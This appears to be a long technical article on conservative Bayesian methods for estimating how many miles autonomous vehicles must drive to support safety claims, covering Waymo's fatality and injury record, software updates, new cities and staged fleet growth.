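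Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the floor from historical statistics on catastrophic hardware failures. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a hazard with a probability of 10⁻¹² per mile would occur about three times a year, and one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ about once in 300 years. Accident statistics might support the first figure but hardly the second, and the choice between them changes the requirement by more than 600 million miles.

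### The published comparison

Zhao and colleagues compare their method with three others in two examples. The first starts from RAND's calculation of 4.97 billion miles for a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, with a death rate of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ per mile. Such a car would cause about 43 deaths over that distance. The second example has one death and a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹. The conservative figures use 90% prior confidence, and all rows are for 95% confidence.

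| Method | One death, bound 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 deaths, bound 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 243 million miles | 4.97 billion miles |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The formula above reproduces both conservative figures. The classical row uses an easier test than the other rows. Its two distances are those at which a car with the observed rate in the column heading would pass RAND's test of being better than the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the other rows require confidence in the stricter bound in the heading. An exact classical limit for that stricter bound requires almost the same distances as the uniform prior. For the same bound, then, the conservative method requires about 3.4 times as many miles as the classical one after one death, and about 12 times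 as many after 43. Zhao and colleagues put the second gap at 10 to 20 times, and point out that every method in the table requires a prohibitive amount of driving.

### Earning back a lost claim

Suppose a company's cars have driven *n*₁ miles without a death, which supports some bound at 95% confidence. Then one of them kills someone. Investigators find no design fault, so the company calls it bad luck, keeps its prior belief and asks to continue. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more death-free miles, *n*₂, would restore the same bound. They find the bound that *n*₁ supported, work out the total distance needed for that bound with one death, and subtract *n*₁. With 90% prior confidence and the usual goal and floor, their formulas give these distances:

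| Miles before the death | Bound those miles supported | Extra miles to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.49 billion |
| 762 million | 1.09 × 10⁻⁹ | 12.7 billion |
| 20 billion | 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 66 billion |
| 98 billion | 1.17 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9 billion |
| Without limit | Approaches the goal, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Approaches 9.2 billion |

The extra distance rises at first because a longer record without a death supports a stricter bound, and each mile provides less evidence for a stricter bound. It later falls because the total distance needed with one death levels off at roughly 100 billion miles while the distance already driven keeps growing.

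The low point comes when the total reaches 106 billion miles. Over that distance, a car that exactly met its goal would cause about 12 deaths on average. Having only one is as improbable for such a car as having any is for a car at the floor. Beyond this distance the favourable point returns to the goal, and the floor drops out of the calculation. The extra distance is then

$$n_2\approx\frac{\ln(p/\varepsilon)}{p-\varepsilon},$$

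which tends to 1/*ε* as the bound approaches the goal. That is 9.2 billion miles, the average distance between deaths for a car that just meets its goal. The limit is the same for any prior confidence and any target.

The paper's main text gives 1.06 × 10¹¹ miles as the distance driven before the death at the low point. Its appendix defines the same number as the total, including the extra miles, so the distance before the death is about 98 billion miles. The difference has no practical effect because no fleet has driven close to either distance. A company that had just reached human parity would be in the first row and have to drive more than 21 times as far again.

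### When more driving doesn't help

Every mile adds about *p* to the log odds in favour of the claim, and every death subtracts ln(*p*/*p*_l). For the claim of human parity, each death subtracts 16.2, which cancels the gain from 1.49 billion miles. If deaths occur more often than once per 1.49 billion miles, the worst-case confidence falls as the fleet drives more miles.

A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers were in 2013 would have a fatal mile about every 92 million miles. To demonstrate parity over a long record, a car therefore has to look about 16 times safer than that. For any long record with a steady death rate, the supported bound settles where

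$$p\approx\frac{k}{n}\ln\frac{p}{p_l}.$$

The example with 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles has an observed rate of 5.45 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and the bound is 16 times higher. More miles at the same rate would barely lower it. A car ten times safer than human drivers could never be shown this way to be even as safe as they are, because its bound would settle at about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, 1.7 times the human rate, however far it drove. With a uniform or Jeffreys prior, the bound would converge to the car's true rate.

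Zhao and colleagues defend the large gap as serving public safety, because their method avoids optimistic assumptions hidden in a complete prior. The mathematics supports them, since the stated belief allows a prior with no probability near the observed rate.

But after 43 deaths that prior is very hard to take seriously. Under it, the car's fatality rate is either at the floor, where the expected number of deaths over 78.9 billion miles is 0.00008, or just above the bound, where it is 688. The prior gives the actual record a probability of less than 10⁻²⁰⁰, and a statistician would normally discard a prior that made the data this improbable. Owhadi and Scovel identified this weakness in choosing the worst prior after seeing the data.

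Extreme caution is at least defensible after a single death, but after dozens the gap looks more like a defect of the partial belief, which specifies too little for the record to correct it. Suppose the assessor adds one more belief, that half of her 90% confidence lies between a tenth of the goal and the goal. After one death, she then needs 767 million miles to claim human parity instead of 1.56 billion, and the long-run gap shrinks from about 16 times to about 7. To justify this belief, she would need evidence that the car is probably not much better than its goal, which is an unusual thing to ask of a safety engineer. Such evidence might come from crashes that no driver could avoid.

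### The deaths in Waymo's record

Some deaths occurred during Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, and whether those deaths count depends on how the assessor defines the event. The Denver news outlet Westword counted three fatal collisions by late August 2026 and reported that Waymo's cars were not considered at fault in any of them.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in standing traffic. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. An earlier self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver behind the wheel.
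- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then struck him. The federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, puts the Waymo's speed at 8 miles per hour.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man who was crossing the street outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to police quoted in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

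The count may have risen since then. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported that a collision involving two Waymos on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries.

The Dallas death is excluded because it came after the June cut-off and outside the five metropolitan areas that the mileage covers. That leaves two deaths if the event is any fatal crash involving the car, and none if the car must be to blame. The table below applies the method to both counts, and to a single death for comparison. It only illustrates the method, and shouldn't be read as an assessment of the cars. It assumes 90% prior confidence in the usual goal and treats the fleet as one unchanging car, although Waymo pools miles from many software releases. The figures are upper bounds on fatal miles per 100 million, with 95% confidence.

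| Deaths counted | Conservative, floor 10⁻¹⁵ | Conservative, floor 10⁻¹² | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.7 | 2.3 |

The human rate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02. With no counted deaths, the conservative method supports a claim that the cars are about three and a half times safer than human drivers. One death raises the conservative bound by a factor of 24, to nearly seven times the human rate, but raises the classical bound by only about 60%. With two deaths and the lower floor, a claim of parity with the 2026 human rate would require 3.2 billion miles in total. At the early 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, reaching that total would take more than 14 further years without another death.

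Counting only deaths for which the car was to blame gives the attractive first row, but the national benchmark includes every road death, whoever caused it. A matching human rate would also have to exclude deaths for which the driver was not to blame. Blame is also hard to settle from crash reports. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and the reviewers called fault mixed or unclear in only four of the 78. They also found that Waymo's likely mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place, so a collision from behind does not always clear the car.

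Counting every involvement causes two other problems. The national rate counts a death once however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas a fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that was involved. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so the comparison makes the fleet look somewhat worse than it is. The floor is also too low. Other drivers would still hit a flawless car from behind, and some of them would die, surely far more often than once in 10¹⁵ miles. This may happen more often than the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ allows, in which case nobody could be 90% confident that a car in ordinary traffic meets that goal. An assessor therefore has to choose which event to count before setting the goal or the floor.

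### The injury record

Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths alone because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Injuries are common enough to compare. Its figures, which count crashes regardless of fault, imply about 183 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the figure of about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police. IIHS added that the federal data are too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

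By any ordinary statistical standard, Waymo's 183 injury crashes, against 1,024 expected at the human benchmark rate, show that its crash rate is lower. The conservative method's conclusion depends on the floor assumed for the crash rate. Suppose the claimed bound is the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, with 90% prior confidence in a goal five times stricter. Waymo's observed rate of 0.67 is better than even that goal. Yet the worst-case confidence that Waymo beats human drivers is practically 100% if the floor is one-hundredth of the human rate and practically zero if it is one-thousandth.

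Few assessors could say which of those floors is right, but they don't have to if they also believe that half of the 90% lies between a tenth of the goal and the goal. The worst-case confidence is then practically 100% whatever the floor.

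## Do miles driven by an earlier version or in another city count?

The Waymo calculation treated the fleet as one unchanging car, although its miles come from many software releases and several cities. On a strict view, every update and every new city resets the count to zero. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, is this strict and accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They think it reasonable to object that this is too harsh, since small changes rarely ruin a system and the assessor can still learn something from the earlier record.

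Other rules let a new product be justified by comparison with an old one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least as good as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give both examples and observe that nobody seemed to have put such "no worse than before" arguments into mathematical form. When these arguments are formalised, the old product's record often supports the new one less than its owner would expect.

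### Two failure rates and one comparison

Zhao and colleagues work with two unknown failure probabilities per mile. *X* belongs to the old version, which has driven *n*_A miles without a fatality, and *Y* to the new version, which has driven *n*_B. The same algebra covers one version in two cities, with *X* for the city where the car has already driven and *Y* for the one it is about to enter. The assessor states two beliefs, along with the usual floor *p*_l for both rates:

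$$\Pr(X\le\varepsilon)=\theta,\qquad \Pr(Y\le X)=\varphi.$$

The first is her prior confidence that the old version meets its engineering goal. The second is her confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. She makes no direct claim about how safe the new version is, so all her support for it must come from comparing it with the old one.

Suppose *θ* is 90% and *φ* is 80%. She gives a 10% probability to the old version missing its goal and 20% to the new version being worse than the old one. If these cases don't overlap, the probability that both statements hold is only 70%. In general, this probability is guaranteed to be at least *θ* + *φ* − 1. If *φ* is at most 1 − *θ*, the two statements might never hold together, because the new version might be no worse only in cases where the old one misses its goal. The worst-case confidence in the new version is then zero, whatever the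 mileage.

When *φ* is larger than that, the worst-case prior has three points. Zhao and colleagues find them the same way as the two points for a single version, but they start from seven regions of possible pairs of rates.

| Old version's rate | New version's rate | Prior probability | With *θ* = 90%, *φ* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | At the goal | *θ* + *φ* − 1 | 70% |
| Just above the bound | Just above the bound | 1 − *θ* | 10% |
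| At the floor | Just above the bound | 1 − *φ* | 20% |

At the first point, both versions just meet the goal. At the second, the old version was never good enough, and the new one is no worse but no better. At the third, the old version was almost perfect and the change spoiled it, leaving a car that narrowly fails the claim. Only the first point supports the claim, so the posterior confidence in the new version is

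$$\frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}.$$

The last term in the denominator is the main problem. Miles driven by the old version hardly reduce it, because an almost perfect car would have produced the same clean record.

### What 69 million old miles are worth

In the published example, the old version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The developers then release a new version, and the assessor wants the same confidence in that. (Zhao and colleagues at one point describe this claim as "100 times safer than humans", but the bound in their calculation is the human rate itself.)

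If she is certain that the new version is no worse, the third point disappears. Old and new miles then count equally, and the new version needs no driving of its own. With *φ* at 99%, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, so one percentage point of doubt adds more than a quarter of the original test's mileage. With *φ* at 80%, Zhao and colleagues report about 170 million miles, and their formula gives 177 million.

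The probability of driving 69 million miles without a fatality is 0.47 for a car at the bound, 0.99 for a car at the goal, and almost 1 for a car at the floor. The old record therefore roughly halves the weight of the second point and leaves the third unchanged. With *φ* at 80%, it raises the worst-case confidence in the new version only from 70% to 74%, and the remaining evidence has to come from the new version's own miles.

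The formula gives these requirements for other mileages and levels of confidence, all for 95% confidence in human parity and with 90% prior confidence in the old version's goal:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No old miles | 69 million old miles | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | 0 | 0 | 867 million |
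| 95% | 112 million | 72 million | 20 million | 111 million | 1.02 billion |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 167 million | 258 million | 1.17 billion |

If *φ* is below about 96%, new miles are needed no matter how many old miles were driven. At 80%, at least 161 million new miles are needed.

### Too good to be true

Along each of the lower three rows, the requirement eventually rises again. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. A car that exactly meets the goal would average one fatal mile in about 9.2 billion. If the old version drives much further than that without one, the record becomes evidence that it is far better than its goal. But the assessor's beliefs don't rule out that the old version is this good only at the third point, where the new version is inadequate. In that case, each further mile the old version drives without a fatality moves probability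 from the first point to the third. If the new version does no driving, the worst-case confidence in it eventually falls to zero.

For fatalities, with *φ* at 80%, the turning point comes at 358 million old miles, and the requirement for the new version then rises by only one mile for every 99 that the old one drives. The effect matters much sooner for claims that a developer could actually establish. For the vehicle in a restricted area, with a goal of 10⁻⁴, a bound of 10⁻³, and the same floor and 90% and 80% beliefs, the turning point comes after about 1,500 old miles. If the old version has driven 100,000 miles without a failure, the new one needs about 13,000 miles. An assessor who knew nothing of the old version and had 90% prior confidence in the new one would ask for 830.

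### Why starting afresh can look cheaper

The same oddity appears in the fatality example, where the new version needs 177 million miles, more than twice the 69 million that the old version needed. The assessor might ask why she shouldn't ignore the old version and assess the new one from scratch. Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, although comparing the results with and without it can be informative. They add that the two assessments start from different beliefs. A fresh assessment starts with 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal, while the two-version model replaces this with the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one.

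The second reply explains most of the gap but not all of it. Salako and colleagues later solved the case in which the assessor has 90% confidence in the goal for both versions. Applied to the fatality example with 69 million old miles, their formulas require 11 million new miles when *φ* is 99% and 47 million when it is 95%. At 80% they require 81 million, still more than a fresh start would. The requirement is the same for any *φ* between 10% and 90%, so an assessor who is less confident in the comparison than in the goal gains nothing by estimating *φ* precisely.

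Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace the remaining penalty to the worst-case prior, which now includes a case in which the old version is certain to fail on every mile and the new one meets its goal. A single clean mile by the old version rules this case out and removes the support it gave to the new version. With *φ* at 95%, that first mile lowers the worst-case confidence in the new version from 90% to 89.5%.

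Some priors treat a car's first mile without a death as evidence against its successor, which no engineer believes. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such priors, since experience wouldn't normally support them, and suggest several explanations. The assessor may have left out something the evidence implies, or made a mistake in translating it into probabilities. Or the prior may be the extreme case of a family of reasonable ones, in which case she cannot exclude it merely because she dislikes the result. They also warn against trying several forms of the improvement belief and keeping the one that needs the fewest miles, since the choice has to be based on the evidence.

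### No worse, however good the old version was

The most obvious missing belief is that the comparison holds whatever the old version's true rate is. The statement Pr(*Y* ≤ *X*) = 80% is an average over all the rates the old version might have, so it can be true even if the new version is better whenever the old one is poor and worse whenever the old one is excellent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call unconditional improvement, which requires the probability that *Y* is no greater than *X* to be *φ* within every range of possible values of *X*.

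They contrast two ways of replacing a system. In one, a team builds the replacement from scratch using better methods, whose products have usually beaten those of the older methods. This record supports only the claim that the new system is better on average, because the old one may have been an unusually good product of a poor process. In the other, engineers add an independent safety monitor to the existing system. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the old system would have failed in every situation where the new one fails, so the new one is no worse however good the old one was. The remaining doubt is whether there are mistakes in the design or the analysis.

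Under this condition, clean miles by the old version always help. For *φ* greater than *θ*, the worst-case confidence rises towards a limit as the old record grows:

$$\lim_{n_A\to\infty}\Pr(Y\le p\mid n_A,n_B)=\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}}.$$

This is the one-version formula with *φ* in place of *θ*. An endless clean record for the old version is therefore equivalent to prior confidence *φ* that the new version meets the goal. With *φ* at 95%, confidence in the new version approaches 95% before it drives a mile. Under the average statement, 100 billion clean miles by the old version would reduce the same figure to 0.03%.

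The monitor argument is less secure for a car than for a reactor protection system. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money, but unnecessary braking can cause a crash. If it does, the new car's failures are no longer a subset of the old car's, so the argument holds only to the extent that false alarms are harmless.

### Reusing the old version's distribution

Littlewood and colleagues studied a different quantity, the expected probability that the new system fails on its next demand, and used test results only from the new system. The worst case behaves much as it does for the single system that Bishop and colleagues studied. For an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure of the comparison, the worst-case expected value is about 0.11 before testing, 0.0051 after 10 demands without a failure and 0.00104 after 1,000. It never falls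 below 0.001 unless she also believes that the old system may be much better. If she is 50% sure that the old system has no faults, the value after 10,000 demands without a failure is 0.000037.

They also found that using the whole probability distribution for the old system as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's distribution has a mean failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free demands on the new system, reusing that distribution gives an expected failure probability of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, while the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high.

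Like the uniform prior for a car, the old system's distribution puts some of its doubt on very bad systems, which testing soon rules out. In those cases, a new system that is certain to be no worse could still be moderately bad, which is harder for testing to detect. In Zhao and colleagues' calculation, counting old miles in full when *φ* is 100% is safe because the worst-case prior already puts the doubt just above the bound.

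Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, combine the old system's operating record with an assessor's beliefs. The assessor has some prior confidence that the design contains no faults, and some confidence from analysis that the change did no harm. They find that operation before the change can add substantially to trust in the changed system, especially while that system has little operating experience, but the benefit is limited and depends on how strong the analysis of the change is. Freedom from design faults is plausible for a small safety monitor but hard to believe of a neural network, which nearly always gets some inputs wrong.

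### What could justify the comparison for a new city?

The best argument for counting miles from another city is that the new city has the same kinds of driving but less of the harder kinds. Salako and colleagues make this argument for systems tested under deliberately stressful conditions. Suppose a car's fatality rate is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per mile in dry weather and 2 × 10⁻⁸ in rain. In a city where it rains on 30% of miles, the overall rate is 7.4 × 10⁻⁹. In one where it rains on 10%, the rate is 3.8 × 10⁻⁹. An assessor who knows that rain is worse and that the car behaves the same way in each kind of weather in both cities can conclude that the second city is safer without knowing the rate for either kind of weather.

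The argument fails if the new city has a kind of driving that the old one lacked. If 2% of miles in the second city are on snow instead of dry road, and the rate on snow is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the overall rate rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is worse than the human benchmark. No one could have learned this from the first city's record. Littlewood and colleagues cite a case of the same mistake, in which engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

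### What could justify it for a retrained network?

Retraining is a harder case than either a new monitor or an easier city. A conventional bug fix changes a known piece of code, and even that sometimes introduces new faults. Retraining can change a network's response to any input, including those it used to handle well, so nobody can show that the new network's failures are a subset of the old one's. Unconditional improvement is also implausible, because the better the old network was, the less retraining can improve it and the more it can degrade it. The third point of the worst-case prior, where the old version is excellent and the change has spoiled it, is therefore less implausible for retraining than for most other changes.

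Zhao and colleagues list possible sources of confidence: accelerated testing in simulators before each release, libraries of regression tests that repeat situations earlier versions handled correctly, and training under safety constraints. They think a sound argument that every update makes the car safer does not yet exist and may be infeasible, although restricting how the network trains might help. (*φ* is a weaker requirement, since it concerns one update and allows for doubt.) Regression tests give good evidence that the new network has kept what earlier versions learned. They give little evidence about the rare situations outside the library, where fatal errors are most likely to remain.

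Records of past updates could in principle be used to estimate the doubt, 1 − *φ*. Salako and colleagues propose basing it on how often similar changes have made similar systems less reliable, which requires logs that separate one version from another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a log for a safety monitor. For each decision, the log records the software version and driving conditions such as "urban, day, dry".

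Even with perfect logs, justifying a high *φ* takes a long history of updates. To show with 95% classical confidence that fewer than 1% of updates do harm, a developer would need about 300 consecutive comparable updates, none of them harmful. For fatality rates, the developer could not confirm that none was harmful, because no version drives far enough. The developer could count minor crashes or simulated failures instead, but *φ* would then describe those events, and the assessor would need a further argument that an update which reduces them does not increase deaths. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified such a belief, even for conventional software.

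## Can a fleet start driving before the claim is established?

Cars would have to drive tens of millions of miles on public roads before an assessor could claim that they are safe enough to be there. Developers therefore start with a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) model this practice mathematically in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They ask how likely the next stretch of driving is to be free of accidents, rather than whether the long-run accident rate is below some bound.

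The question is easier to answer for a short stretch of driving, because even a bad car has little opportunity to do harm. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers has only about a 1% chance of killing someone in its next 100,000 miles. An assessor who can't rule out such a car might still accept 100,000 miles of driving, then use the result to decide whether to allow the next million.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same reasoning for airliners. Flight tests before certification might number about 1,000, whereas the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights. Nobody can show in advance that software will complete that many flights without failing. At first, confidence is needed only for, say, six months of flying by a few aircraft. If no failures occur, that record supports another six months with a larger fleet.

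### The chance of a clean next stretch

The underlying mathematics comes from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013). The assessor states one belief, a prior confidence *θ* that the system has no design fault that could cause an accident, so that its failure probability is exactly zero. Worn tyres and reckless drivers in other vehicles don't count as design faults.

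A faultless system survives any distance, so the chance of accident-free operation never falls below *θ*, the probability that the system is faultless. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will handle them all, an assessor would have to show a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per demand, or be 90% sure that the system has no faults. Confidence that the system has no faults also carries over to a new setting if the range of demands and the correct responses stay the same, because a faultless system handles every demand correctly, however often it arises.

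Suppose the fleet has driven *n* miles without an accident and the assessor wants to know about the next *t* miles. The worst prior puts all her doubt, 1 − *θ*, at a single failure probability *x*. To prove this, Strigini and Povyakalo replace any spread of doubtful values with the one value that makes the clean record equally likely. The replacement can only lower the chance of a clean future, because a spread includes some better cars, and those are the likeliest to have survived the past and to survive the next stretch too. The worst-case chance is therefore the smallest value, over all *x*, of

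$$R(x)=\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-x)^{n+t}}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-x)^{n}}.$$

A very dangerous car would almost certainly have crashed already, and a nearly perfect one is unlikely to crash soon, so the worst *x* lies in between. Suppose *θ* is 90% and the fleet has driven a million miles without an accident. If the doubtful car has an accident every 100,000 miles on average, the chance of driving another million miles without one is practically 100%. If it has one every 100 million miles, the chance is 99.9%. The chance is lowest, at 97.4%, if it has one every 1.4 million miles.

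Only *θ* and the ratio *r* = *t*/*n* affect the result. To see why, write *u* for (1 − *x*)ⁿ, the doubtful car's chance of producing the clean record:

$$R=\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)u^{1+r}}{\theta+(1-\theta)u}.$$

As *x* runs from 0 to 1, *u* runs from 1 to 0 whatever the mileage, so the minimum depends on *n* and *t* only through their ratio. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$R_{\min}=(1+r)u^{r},\qquad \theta\left[1-(1+r)u^{r}\right]=(1-\theta)\,r\,u^{1+r}.$$

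When the next stretch is as long as the last, the second equation is a quadratic and the answer simplifies to

$$R_{\min}=\frac{2\sqrt{\theta}}{1+\sqrt{\theta}}.$$

The worst-case chance of a clean run over a further distance equal to the past mileage is 97% for *θ* = 90%, 83% for *θ* = 50% and 48% for *θ* = 10%. Strigini and Povyakalo report consistent figures of more than 95% for *θ* = 90% and "above 80%" for *θ* = 50%. Even a sceptic with *θ* = 10% can be fairly confident over shorter distances, since the worst-case chance of a clean run over a further tenth of the past mileage is 90%. Over much longer distances, the worst-case chance falls toward *θ*.

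Strigini and Povyakalo show that a uniform prior for the doubtful values would again be too optimistic. With *θ* = 50% and 1,000 demands without a failure, it gives a 0.05% chance of failure in the next 1,000. The worst case is 17%, about 340 times as high.

### Growing the fleet

Bishop and colleagues fix the required chance of no accident and calculate how far the fleet may drive before the worst-case chance falls below it, a distance they call the confidence horizon. This distance is always a multiple of the miles already driven. Their table gives the prior confidence needed for each multiple, and the equations above reproduce it. The second column converts the multiple into calendar time for a fleet that gains cars at a constant rate.

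| Horizon as a multiple of past miles | Horizon as a multiple of past time, growing fleet | *θ* needed for 90% | *θ* needed for 95% | *θ* needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Bishop and colleagues write that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air". An assessor who wants to make a prediction about 100 times as much driving as the record contains needs almost as much confidence beforehand as she wants afterward.

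Even modest multiples let mileage grow very fast. With *θ* = 92% and a 95% target, a fleet may drive five times its past clean miles at each stage, so 1,000 clean miles allow 5,000 more, then 30,000 more. Seven clean stages bring the total to 280 million miles, slightly beyond the RAND distance, and the worst-case confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then over 99%. Each stage has a worst-case accident risk of 5%, but the risk over all seven is at most 8%, because a faultless car never crashes.

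The simplest deployment policy Bishop and colleagues study is a pilot with a fixed number of vehicles. If the horizon is five times the record, two clean months support the other ten months of a one-year trial. If a factory instead adds vehicles to the fleet at a constant rate, the total miles driven grow with the square of the time, so one clean year supports only about another year and a half, whatever the rate.

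A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon. In one example, a factory has been running for five years and the horizon is 7.2 years. Opening a second identical factory cuts it to 5.8 years. A fourfold increase in output cuts it to 4.5 years, and the horizon takes three more failure-free years to recover.

In another example, five vehicles for restricted places such as mines run for two years, and then production adds ten a month. The horizon then falls to about 10 months, whereas it would have been ten years with the original five vehicles alone. If production instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

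In the same example, Bishop and colleagues say that confidence in all of the fleet's remaining operation reaches 95% "early in the fleet lifetime". Under their assumptions, this happens about 13 years into a fleet life of roughly 41 years, when about three quarters of the vehicles have entered service. For most of the production run, the decision to build more vehicles therefore relies on confidence in only a limited period of future operation.

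### The first stage

The scheme cannot justify the first miles driven. The horizon is a multiple of past miles, so it is zero when there are none, and the worst-case chance of completing the first stage without an accident is just the prior confidence, *θ*. In Bishop and colleagues' example for ordinary road cars, the assessor has 80% prior confidence and requires a 90% chance of no accident, which gives a horizon of three times the past miles. (The paper gives the accepted accident risk as "at most 90%", evidently a slip for 10%.) One car drives for the first month, three cars for the second and nine for the third. The later stages meet the requirement, but the worst-case chance that the first car completes its first month without an accident is only 80%.

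*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers the same problem for a new aircraft. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight, and certain that it is at most one in 1,000. The worst-case risk on the next flight is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the 1% doubt, so proving an even stricter claim with the same confidence would barely reduce it.

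At this stage, it helps to have a second, weaker claim that holds even if the main one is wrong. Strigini calls this a backup claim in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), and notes that such claims limit the initial risk but stop helping after a while. For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is faultless and is sure that, even if it isn't, it causes at most one accident per million miles. The backup claim raises the worst-case chance of driving the first 100,000 miles without an accident from 90% to 99%. Once the car has driven about 720,000 miles without an accident, the backup claim no longer affects the worst-case forecast for an equally long stretch ahead, because the accident rate that produces that forecast is by then below one per million miles.

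### Cars that cannot be faultless

Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a vehicle in a mine or factory has a failure probability of zero, but not that an ordinary road car does. For road cars, they suggest using confidence in a very low bound instead, and treating that bound as zero while the fleet's mileage is small.

An exact answer for any number of intervals follows from Salako and Muhammad's 2025 work. After a clean record, the worst prior concentrates the probability in each interval as close as possible to a single failure probability, the pivot. A car at the pivot is risky enough to lower the forecast but safe enough to have plausibly avoided a crash so far. If the assessor's only belief is *θ* confidence in a goal *ε*, the result is the fault-free figure multiplied by (1 − *ε*)ᵗ, the chance that a car with failure probability exactly *ε* survives the next stretch.

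In the fatality example, the goal is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and the car has driven 69 million miles without a death. For an assessor who started with 90% confidence that the car meets the goal, the worst-case probability of another 69 million miles without a death is 97%. For one who started with 10% confidence, it is 48%, compared with 47% for human drivers at the 2013 rate. The second assessor can therefore predict that the next 69 million miles will be about as safe as human driving, although her worst-case confidence that the car's long-run death rate is as low as the human rate is only 19%.

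### When "no accidents" is the wrong standard

The standard's strictness depends on the size of the fleet. In the road-car example, the nine cars may drive another 390,000 kilometres with a worst-case accident risk of 10%. Human drivers would have about a 0.3% chance of causing a death over that distance, so if "accident" means a death, the permitted risk is 38 times as high. If it means any crash with a reported injury, human drivers would cover that distance without one only about 40% of the time, so requiring a 90% chance of no accident is very strict.

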